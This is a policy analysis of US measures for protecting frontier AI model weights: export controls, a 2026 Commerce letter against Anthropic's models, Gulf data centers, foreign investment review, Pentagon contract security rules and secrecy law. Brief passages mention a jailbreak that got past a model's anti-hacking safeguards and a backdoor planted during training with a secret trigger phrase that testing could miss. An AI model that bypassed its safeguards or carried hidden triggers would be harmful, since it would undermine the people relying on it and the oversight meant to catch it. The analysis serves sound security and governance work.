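The regulations don't cover technology that its owner has published. A developer can post its weights online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, can download them, even if it would need a license to send the same file privately to a laboratory in Beijing. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that the developer loses control of the weights once they are posted.

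### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration put the weights of advanced closed models on the export control list for the first time. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the AI Diffusion Rule gave them their own entry, 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used in its AI law. Models with published weights were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best published one.

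The AI diffusion rule would have let trusted companies store controlled weights abroad at sites that met the rule's security standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* also describes its security requirements for storing advanced chips. A large cloud company could have gotten a general authorization for its overseas data centers instead of applying for each shipment. In return, it would have had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for unclassified cloud services, and keep no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies.

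This was the closest the United States has come to a binding security standard for frontier model weights, but it covered only weights that left the country. A developer that kept its weights in California had no new duty to protect them from foreign intelligence services.

The rule's effectiveness was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Industry and some allied governments had also objected, partly because the rule limited how many chips most countries could buy.

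### What governs now

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months but was not enforced. On November 19, 2026, the bureau formally rescinded most of it, including the entry for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. A developer can now send its weights to most countries without a license. It still needs one to send them to an embargoed destination, or if it knows that a Chinese military intelligence agency will use them.

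The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls chips rather than models. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips, but many have rented them in data centers abroad. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

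Chip controls can make a stolen model less useful, since the thief needs chips to run it. But the threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of the bureau's performance measure, which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A model with 2 terabytes of weights fits in the memory of 25 H100s. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to run dozens of copies of a stolen American model and stay below the threshold. The threshold would be a much greater obstacle to training a new frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips.

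### The letter of June 12

Commerce was not enforcing the entry for weights, which remained in the regulations, but it used other parts of export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had just widely released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected customers because of the model's hacking abilities. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could access either model, including foreign nationals in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic.

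The government used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for something it could previously export without one. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

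The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Emerging technology.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence.** The regulations let the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

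The second ground has some factual support, since a model that can find unknown software flaws would be useful to those services. But it is hard to see how a risk from a few countries justified a ban on every foreign national. Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a ban.

Both grounds also depend on remote use being an export. Commerce could argue that a customer who distills a model takes away some of the technology, so access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the regulations already cover a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though skilled programmers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Congress also seems to have doubted that the bureau had this power, since in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant it.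 On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

### Why Commerce did it, and how it ended

The government and Anthropic gave different reasons for the export controls. The government said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

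Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a far less serious problem. In the demonstration the company reviewed, someone had used the jailbreak to find a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible today, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. Outsiders can't judge who was right, because neither side has published the demonstration.

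Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Commerce dropped Mythos's license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable stayed offline until Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day.

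In return for the removal of controls on its models, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

### Licensing in practice

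The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the directive the same preclearance regime that the June executive order had disclaimed. In October, Conner described the result in *Lawfare* as a new "de facto" licensing system. He had argued this at greater length in August for the Center for American Progress, saying that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did.

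His best evidence is the limited release of GPT-5.6, on the same day Commerce partly reopened access to Mythos. OpenAI had planned an open launch. No law or letter compelled it to accept the government's request for a limited release, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On July 8, news came that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, wording that implies OpenAI needed permission.

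The comparison with licensing makes the controls look fairer than they were. A licensing agency normally publishes its criteria, sets a deadline for its decision and lets the applicant appeal. Anthropic received a letter on a Friday evening and had to negotiate to have the controls lifted. On the other hand, the controls covered one company for 19 days, and no developer has tested what would happen if it refused a request.

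Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic's position is similar. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block unsafe models only days before the letter arrived.

### Did the order protect Anthropic?

The ban did little to protect Anthropic's technology from theft. The stated worry was that users would use Fable to attack other people's computers. Anthropic's weights stayed on its own servers before, during and after the ban, and the published terms did not require the company to guard them better.

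The shutdown must have stopped anyone from distilling the two models while it lasted. A narrower ban on foreign users would probably have done less, since distillers already use false identities and resellers to hide their locations. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity could help for longer if the agencies use the reports to warn other developers.

The order may also have made the company less secure for a while. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models for two weeks, and Rozenshtein warned that those employees could include the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

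The power to shut off a model also caused diplomatic friction. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. If an ally had its own frontier developer, hostile states would have another set of weights to steal.

### Data centers in the Gulf

Companies need a license to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, so the Commerce Department can set security terms for data centers there. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. American companies are to operate the data centers, and the UAE promised to align its security rules with U.S. rules and prevent the diversion of chips. The Emirati company G42 is building a 1-gigawatt part of the campus, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI to use.

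In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. It said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't publish them. Officials have mostly talked publicly about who gets the chips and who uses them. They haven't said whether the sites must be able to withstand an attempt to steal a model, or which attackers they must be able to stop.

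No published US rule forbids a developer from storing model weights in the Gulf. Some weights are presumably there already, since Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and running a model requires a copy of its weights. The unpublished licenses may restrict which models can go there, but the rescinded diffusion rule would have set a public minimum for protecting weights.

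A host government has unusual advantages in stealing a model. It issues the staff's visas, supplies the electricity and commands the police, and it could pressure a technician whose family lives in the country. Encryption helps while weights are in storage or moving between machines, but today's chips don't reliably protect weights in use from someone with physical control of the machine. The safest arrangement would be to run only older or weaker models in the Gulf and keep the strongest one at home. The developer would lose some sales, but a search of the building would put much less at risk.

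The terms of a deal can also improve security. G42 agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, under an assurance agreement that involved the US and UAE governments. If Washington had refused all cooperation, G42 might have kept the equipment and bought more. This is an argument for selling chips to the Gulf under strict conditions, but people outside government can't easily tell how strict the current conditions are.

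### When a foreign stake triggers review

Gulf governments also own shares in American developers. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can examine such deals for threats to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the departments of defense, justice and commerce. The investor's rights matter more than the size of the stake.

| What the foreign investor gets | What the committee can do |
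|---|---|
| Control of the company | Review the deal, whatever the company's business |
| A board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in decisions about key technology or data | Review the deal if the company works with critical technology or infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data |
| At least 25 percent of the votes, when a foreign government owns 49 percent or more of the investor | Require notice at least 30 days before completion, if the company falls into one of those categories |
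| A small stake with none of these rights | Generally nothing |

The definition of critical technology depends partly on the export control list. The diffusion rule's entry for weights would have clearly made leading developers' models critical technology, so removing it also removed a simple basis for investment screening. Developers are probably still subject to screening, because they may have other controlled technology and the rules also cover companies that hold certain data, such as health information, on more than a million people.

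A full case takes up to 90 days, or slightly longer in unusual circumstances. If the committee then sends it to the president, he has 15 days to decide. Most investors report deals voluntarily, because the committee can investigate an unreported one years later. Only the president can block a deal or order a sale, but companies often abandon deals once the committee objects. In 2023 the Biden administration reportedly made a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sell its shares in Rain AI, a small American chip designer.

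More often the parties sign an agreement that lets the deal proceed. It might bar the investor from technical information and certain offices, require the government's approval of a director or security officer, and pay an outside monitor to check compliance. Breaking the agreement can cost the parties $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher. (The separate ownership rules for facility clearances apply only to companies that seek classified work, and Britain and China have screening systems of their own.)

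### Gulf money in American developers

MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. The committee keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell which of these deals it reviewed or on what terms it cleared them.

The stakes are probably too small to require notice. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026. At that valuation, a $2 billion investment would buy about half a percent of the company, and a 25 percent stake would cost $95 billion. If the fund also got no board seat or technical information, the committee would generally have no power over the deal.

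Companies can be stricter than the law about who invests in them. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic in early 2024, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund bought almost $500 million of the shares, which had no voting rights. Anthropic was choosing between Gulf states before there was any public sign that the committee was involved.

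### What is left when the investor sees nothing

An investor that owns shares in a developer but has no technical access learns little that would help it copy a model. It may receive financial reports and meet executives, who might talk too freely, but it has no right to see code or enter a research office. Limiting investors' access to information therefore closes a route to a developer's secrets while barely burdening the company.

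A foreign government can seek access to a developer's models without buying shares in the company. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. Refusing Saudi investment would not have prevented such an attempt.

An investor can also gain influence over a developer without getting access to its information. In a July 2025 memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf. He admitted that the prospect of more money in later rounds gives an investor some soft power, which could make its other requests harder to refuse. For example, the investor might ask the developer to put a data center, and eventually its best models, in the investor's country.

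This is more of a concern when the same people are on several sides of the relationship. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, has a government role in intelligence and chairs both MGX, which funds American developers, and G42, which helps build the data centers where they run models. The Commerce Department licenses the chips, while the Treasury-led committee on foreign investment reviews the shareholdings. Each may find its part acceptable, so somebody needs to judge the developer's overall dependence on Abu Dhabi.

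Turning away Gulf money would have a cost. Amodei estimated in his memo that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. The cost for a single round may be more modest. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 by selling 7.9 percent of itself. If excluding Gulf funds had lowered the price investors would pay for the existing company by 5 percent, Anthropic would have had to sell 8.3 percent to raise the same amount, costing its existing owners about $1.4 billion. The cost would be far higher if no other investors filled the gap, because the company would then have to build fewer data centers.

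A developer that lists its shares on a stock exchange can no longer choose its investors this way. A foreign fund can buy shares on the open market and generally has to disclose its holding only above 5 percent, a stake worth many billions of dollars at these valuations. The fund would get the same financial reports as other shareholders but would have no right to see the model weights.

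## Can government contracts raise developers' security?

The US government buys from AI developers, so it can refuse to buy from those with poor security without forcing anything on companies that don't want its business. Its existing contract rules protect government information and the copies of models that agencies use, but mostly leave out the computers where developers train their models. In December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to write rules that could cover more than these do.

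### How a buyer's condition becomes a duty

The Pentagon uses contract clauses to require companies to meet a published security standard. A company must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the same information. If the company lies about its security, the government can sue it under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses. An employee who reports the fraud can receive up to 30 percent of the money recovered.

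Since the end of 2017, the main clause has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Contractors also have 72 hours to report a cyberattack that affects this information.

Cloud services need a separate approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An outside assessor tests the service, an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the provider keeps reporting new flaws. The program has Low, Moderate and High baselines of security controls, and the High baseline contains 410 controls. The military adds its own "impact levels". Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, and level 6 is for information classified up to Secret.

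An approved service can still be exposed to a hostile state. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. American "digital escorts" supervised them, but often lacked the skills to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft ended the practice within days of the report. Nobody has shown that China exploited it, but the case suggests that assessors can check a long list of controls and still miss an obvious question about who has access.

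### Three levels of certification

For years, contractors mostly assessed their own compliance with the 110 requirements. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds outside checks for many of those contractors.

| Level | Information the company holds | What it must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic contract information | 15 basic measures | The company, every year |
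| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 requirements | An outside assessor every three years, or the company itself for some contracts |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information in the most sensitive programs | The 110, plus 24 aimed at state hackers and similar attackers | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

The Pentagon began requiring self-assessments for levels 1 and 2 in contracts on November 10, 2025. It plans to add outside assessments for level 2 in November 2026 and level 3 in November 2027, and to cover every applicable contract from November 2028. It announced the program in 2019 but suspended the first version in 2021 to simplify it, so lasting requirements took six years to reach contracts.

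The Pentagon estimated that an outside level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. The estimate excludes the cost of the defenses themselves, on the grounds that contractors should have had them since 2017. For level 3, it expected a larger company to spend about $21 million once and $4 million a year on the extra measures. A frontier developer could easily afford either level, though the cost of level 2 might lead a machine shop to give up defense work.

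### What the defense industry's record suggests

Foreign states have stolen a great deal from defense contractors. A Senate investigation counted about 50 intrusions and other cyber incidents at contractors for the military's transport command in the year from June 2012. At least 20 were successful intrusions by sophisticated attackers, mostly linked to China, and the command knew about only two of these. In early 2018, just after the deadline for meeting the 110 requirements, Chinese government hackers reportedly took 614 gigabytes from a Navy contractor, including plans for an anti-ship missile. US agencies later warned that Russian state hackers had targeted cleared contractors from 2020 to 2022 and had sometimes kept access for six months or more.

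Some contractors also exaggerated their defenses. The Pentagon's scale runs from −203 to a perfect 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in 2021. A consultant put it at −142 the next year, and the company took 11 months to correct the record. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 that year over several allegations, including that it had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" system. Raytheon and the company that bought its cybersecurity business paid $8.4 million over an internal network that allegedly fell short of the rules.

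Whistleblowers started all three cases, so the cases don't show how common false scores are, but they are a good argument for outside checks. CMMC is too new for anyone to know whether those checks reduce theft.

The Pentagon also helps protect companies with defense contracts through the NSA, which gives them free threat intelligence, scans of their internet-facing systems and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites. These services are most useful to small suppliers that can't afford a security team. A frontier developer probably has its own versions of the scans and the filter, and would gain more from intelligence about the foreign services targeting it.

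### Following one model into the military

If a developer trains a model on its own cluster and sells it to the military for unclassified and classified work, different rules apply in each place the model or the contract's paperwork is kept.

| Place | Main security rules | Weights they protect |
|---|---|---|
| Office systems with sensitive contract files | CMMC and the contract clauses | Usually none |
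| Cloud service for unclassified military work | FedRAMP and impact level 4 or 5 | The copy in that service |
| Classified network | Rules for national security systems | The copy on that network |
| Training cluster | None of these, unless it holds government information | None |

The original weights and the developer's next model therefore stay outside the rules. If a foreign intelligence service copied both from the training cluster, the developer might not have to report the theft to the Pentagon. The cluster would come under the rules if the developer used it to train a version on the military's controlled information. But a sensible company would do that work on a separate system, since contractors routinely isolate government information to keep the rest of their network out of CMMC. A contract solely for off-the-shelf products is exempt from CMMC.

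Anthropic's sales to the military followed much of this route. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models won approval in June 2025 for FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5. The company also received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, the company cannot see the military's questions, change the model or shut it down. These approvals are not designed to secure the place where a developer trains its models.

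This gap is a problem for the military as well as the developer. If a spy planted a backdoor in a model during training, every copy would contain it, including the one on the classified network. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model by giving it realistic prompts and examining the answers. These tests can catch problems in the model's general behavior, but could easily miss a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase.

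### What section 1513 demands

The defense authorization act for 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, took effect on December 18, 2025. One section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), could close the gap. The section orders the defense secretary to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI, then change the Pentagon's contract rules so that companies must follow it. Congress wants the framework to build on existing programs such as CMMC.

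The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft, with stricter security for systems whose theft would do more damage. The top tier, for the most capable AI, must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, which include military command and intelligence networks. That is much stricter than CMMC level 2, and probably closer to RAND's SL4 or SL5 than to the SL3 that OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly reached.

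The section applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts an AI system under a "contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon. The words "other agreement" matter because the Pentagon often buys new technology through special deals that avoid most procurement rules, such as Anthropic's 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years.

Whether the section covers a developer's own weights depends on how the Pentagon interprets the definitions. They include an AI system that the Pentagon has "acquired" and all the components involved in developing it, such as source code, weights, training data and details of the methods. A broad interpretation would cover the original weights on the training cluster and the research insights behind them.

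A developer's lawyers could reply that the Pentagon acquires only a copy of the model, or a subscription to it, and that the company finished training before it signed the contract. They could add that Congress asked for narrowly tailored requirements and was concerned with risks to the Pentagon. The broad reading fits the definitions better, since including source code and training methods makes little sense if the definitions cover only the delivered copy. But the Pentagon has enough discretion to choose the narrow reading. Even the broad reading leaves out any model the Pentagon hasn't acquired, which could be the developer's most capable.

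Congress also told the secretary to weigh better security against slower AI development. It set no deadline for the framework but required a progress update by mid-June 2026. If the new rules take as long as CMMC did, they will first appear in contracts in late 2031.

A contract's value also limits how much its security rules can achieve. A developer would have little reason to spend $1 billion on safeguards just to keep a $200 million agreement, though it might if it expected much larger sales later or if the safeguards also protected its commercial business.

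### The rest of the 2026 act, and the 2027 bill

Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), it requires a department-wide security policy within 180 days and a report on threats and defenses by August 31, 2026. Section 6601 concerns developers more directly. According to Lawfare, it requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states. This guidance is similar to the playbook in the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, so Congress adopted much of that idea without passing the separate bill. The guidance alone doesn't bind anyone, but the Pentagon could copy it into the section 1513 framework.

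By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). An early text from the House Armed Services Committee included a framework for deploying models rapidly and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to PolicyRisk, Senate provisions would give the Pentagon a senior official focused on hostile uses of AI and a strategy for using AI to find and fix software flaws. These proposals mainly concern the Pentagon's own operations.

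A separate bipartisan Senate bill aimed at large AI contractors would create new reporting requirements but leave the accompanying guidance voluntary, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

### The Pentagon blacklists a supplier

The Pentagon can also use its buying power for purposes other than security. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

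Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government issued the formal designation in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

Congress wrote the first law, section 3252, in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems through their suppliers. On August 27, 2026, the district court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon had based its case on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models, and argued instead that it didn't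 trust the company.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work.

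On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings by smaller panels that favored the executive since 2018.

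The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to refuse certain tasks even if it has no access after delivery. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company is free to turn down the military's business, but not to supply a critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses. But the Pentagon could have addressed its concern by buying from another company. Anthropic's lawyer made that point in court, and the government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

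The government's conduct also makes the threat look less serious. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos.

### Memorandum 11 makes it a general rule

In June the White House extended part of this approach to all suppliers of national security AI. Section 2(c) of Memorandum 11 requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval.

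Delivering a model to the military without a remote "off" switch for the developer has some security value, because an intruder in the developer's network could use the switch against the military. But a developer that discovers a backdoor in a delivered model would have to persuade the government to replace it, and the model might stay in use in the meantime.

Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontractors. An agency can end a contract "for convenience", which normally means paying for the work already done. It can also end one "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract and can leave it with extra costs. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026)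 reads the rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. A company that lost its other contracts could still get warnings about foreign hackers if the agency justified the exception to two White House advisers. The partnerships in section 4(c) don't require a contract.

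### Would a developer accept protection from this customer?

The blacklisting gives developers another reason to be wary of showing the NSA their weaknesses, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which imposed it. A list of unfixed security holes would be better evidence of a supply chain risk than anything in the four-page memo. Memorandum 11 doesn't stop officials who help a company from using what they learn against it in a contract dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That is Anthropic's side of the dispute, but a cautious lawyer at another developer would take it seriously.

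So far the dispute has not driven AI companies away from the military. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them to put their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos even while it was suing the government. But these examples are weak evidence that developers would agree to a thorough security test, because companies gain money and influence from selling or demonstrating a model, but not from showing the government an unpatched server.

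The government could make it easier for developers to disclose security weaknesses by promising in writing to keep the findings from contracting officials, except where a flaw endangers a system the military already uses. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is a partial precedent, because it limits how agencies can use threat information from companies to regulate those companies. The Pentagon would lose little by making a similar promise about contracts, since it would never have seen most of these weaknesses without the companies' cooperation.

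## Could frontier AI be made a state secret, as nuclear research was?

Contract rules mostly don't cover a developer's own weights and research, because the company owns them. Nuclear weapons law applies no matter who owns the information, so a physicist who works out a new bomb design at home, without ever seeing a government document, is legally holding a secret. Some people want similar secrecy for frontier AI, usually as part of a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Existing law covers only a small part of the industry's work, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover most of the rest.

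### Three routes to secrecy over private work

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to make energy. This information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, without any decision by an official. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of a Princeton student who designed a bomb from public sources in 1976 and had his work classified by the government.

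They argue that the act may already cover some AI. If a model's answer explains how to build a nuclear weapon, its developer could be illegally communicating Restricted Data, even if the model pieced the answer together from public sources. If a company publishes weights that contain such information, the weights might be born secret. A crime requires, among other things, "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the United States. A developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks would find it hard to deny having such reason, so this condition penalizes candor. However, no court has applied the act to a model, and it clearly doesn't cover a training method unrelated to nuclear weapons.

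The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any subject, but only when someone applies for a patent. If the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026). Each order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it. The Federation of American Scientists' table *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. Private inventors received none of these, compared with 25 in 2023. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors for fiscal year 2025.

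FAS points out that these orders can cover inventions the government neither owns nor controls. But an AI developer can avoid them by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs ordinary classification, covers information produced "by or for" the government, so a model that a company builds for an agency could become classified. The order doesn't apply to weights that a company trains with its own money and data. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The order also forbids classifying basic research that isn't clearly related to national security.

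A president could rewrite that order, but Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find no existing authority to classify AI research in general. They expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires explicit permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

| Law | What brings it into play | What it could reach today | What would need a new statute |
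|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | The subject is nuclear weapons or materials | Answers or published weights that reveal weapon designs | Secrecy for AI methods in general |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent | AI inventions that a developer tries to patent | Methods that a developer keeps as trade secrets |
| Executive order on classification | The government owns, produces, pays for or controls the information | Models and research produced for an agency | Work that a company does for itself |

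### What the courts would allow

A new statute would have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts presume that a "prior restraint", a government order that stops someone from publishing, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

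Only one court has directly considered whether the born-secret rule can justify this kind of order. In 1979 the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees, without using classified documents. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before, and a federal judge blocked it. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. The government dropped the case, *The Progressive* ran its article, and no higher court ruled.

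The decision is a weak legal basis for AI secrecy because it doesn't bind other courts and the judge was dealing with a weapon whose effects were well known. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power. The government has since gained better evidence from models that can break into networks. But it would still have to show that publishing a particular training method would cause immediate harm, even though a reader would need months and a large data center to use the method.

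Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them with each other, but not weights, because weights are instructions to a machine. If they are right, the government would have the least power over research ideas, which are the easiest part of a developer's work to take out of the building.

Staff consent to secrecy would avoid much of the free-speech problem. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review before publication. A secret AI project could ask its staff to sign a similar agreement. Most leading developers already hide their best methods from competitors, so a free-speech challenge would more likely come from a university researcher or a company that wants to publish its model's weights.

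### The fight over cryptography

The US government has tried to restrain civilian computer research before. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a planned encryption conference might break arms export rules. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented his students' papers there himself on the advice of the university's lawyers.

The Invention Secrecy Act caused two more disputes. George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had developed with public research money. He protested publicly and got the order lifted. In 1978 the NSA restricted the "Phasorphone", a device for disguising voices on telephone calls. Its inventors went to the press, and the agency lifted the order months later, according to the article *Invention Secrecy Act*. Aftergood (2007) noted in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007* that no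 court challenge to the constitutionality of orders on private inventors had yet succeeded.

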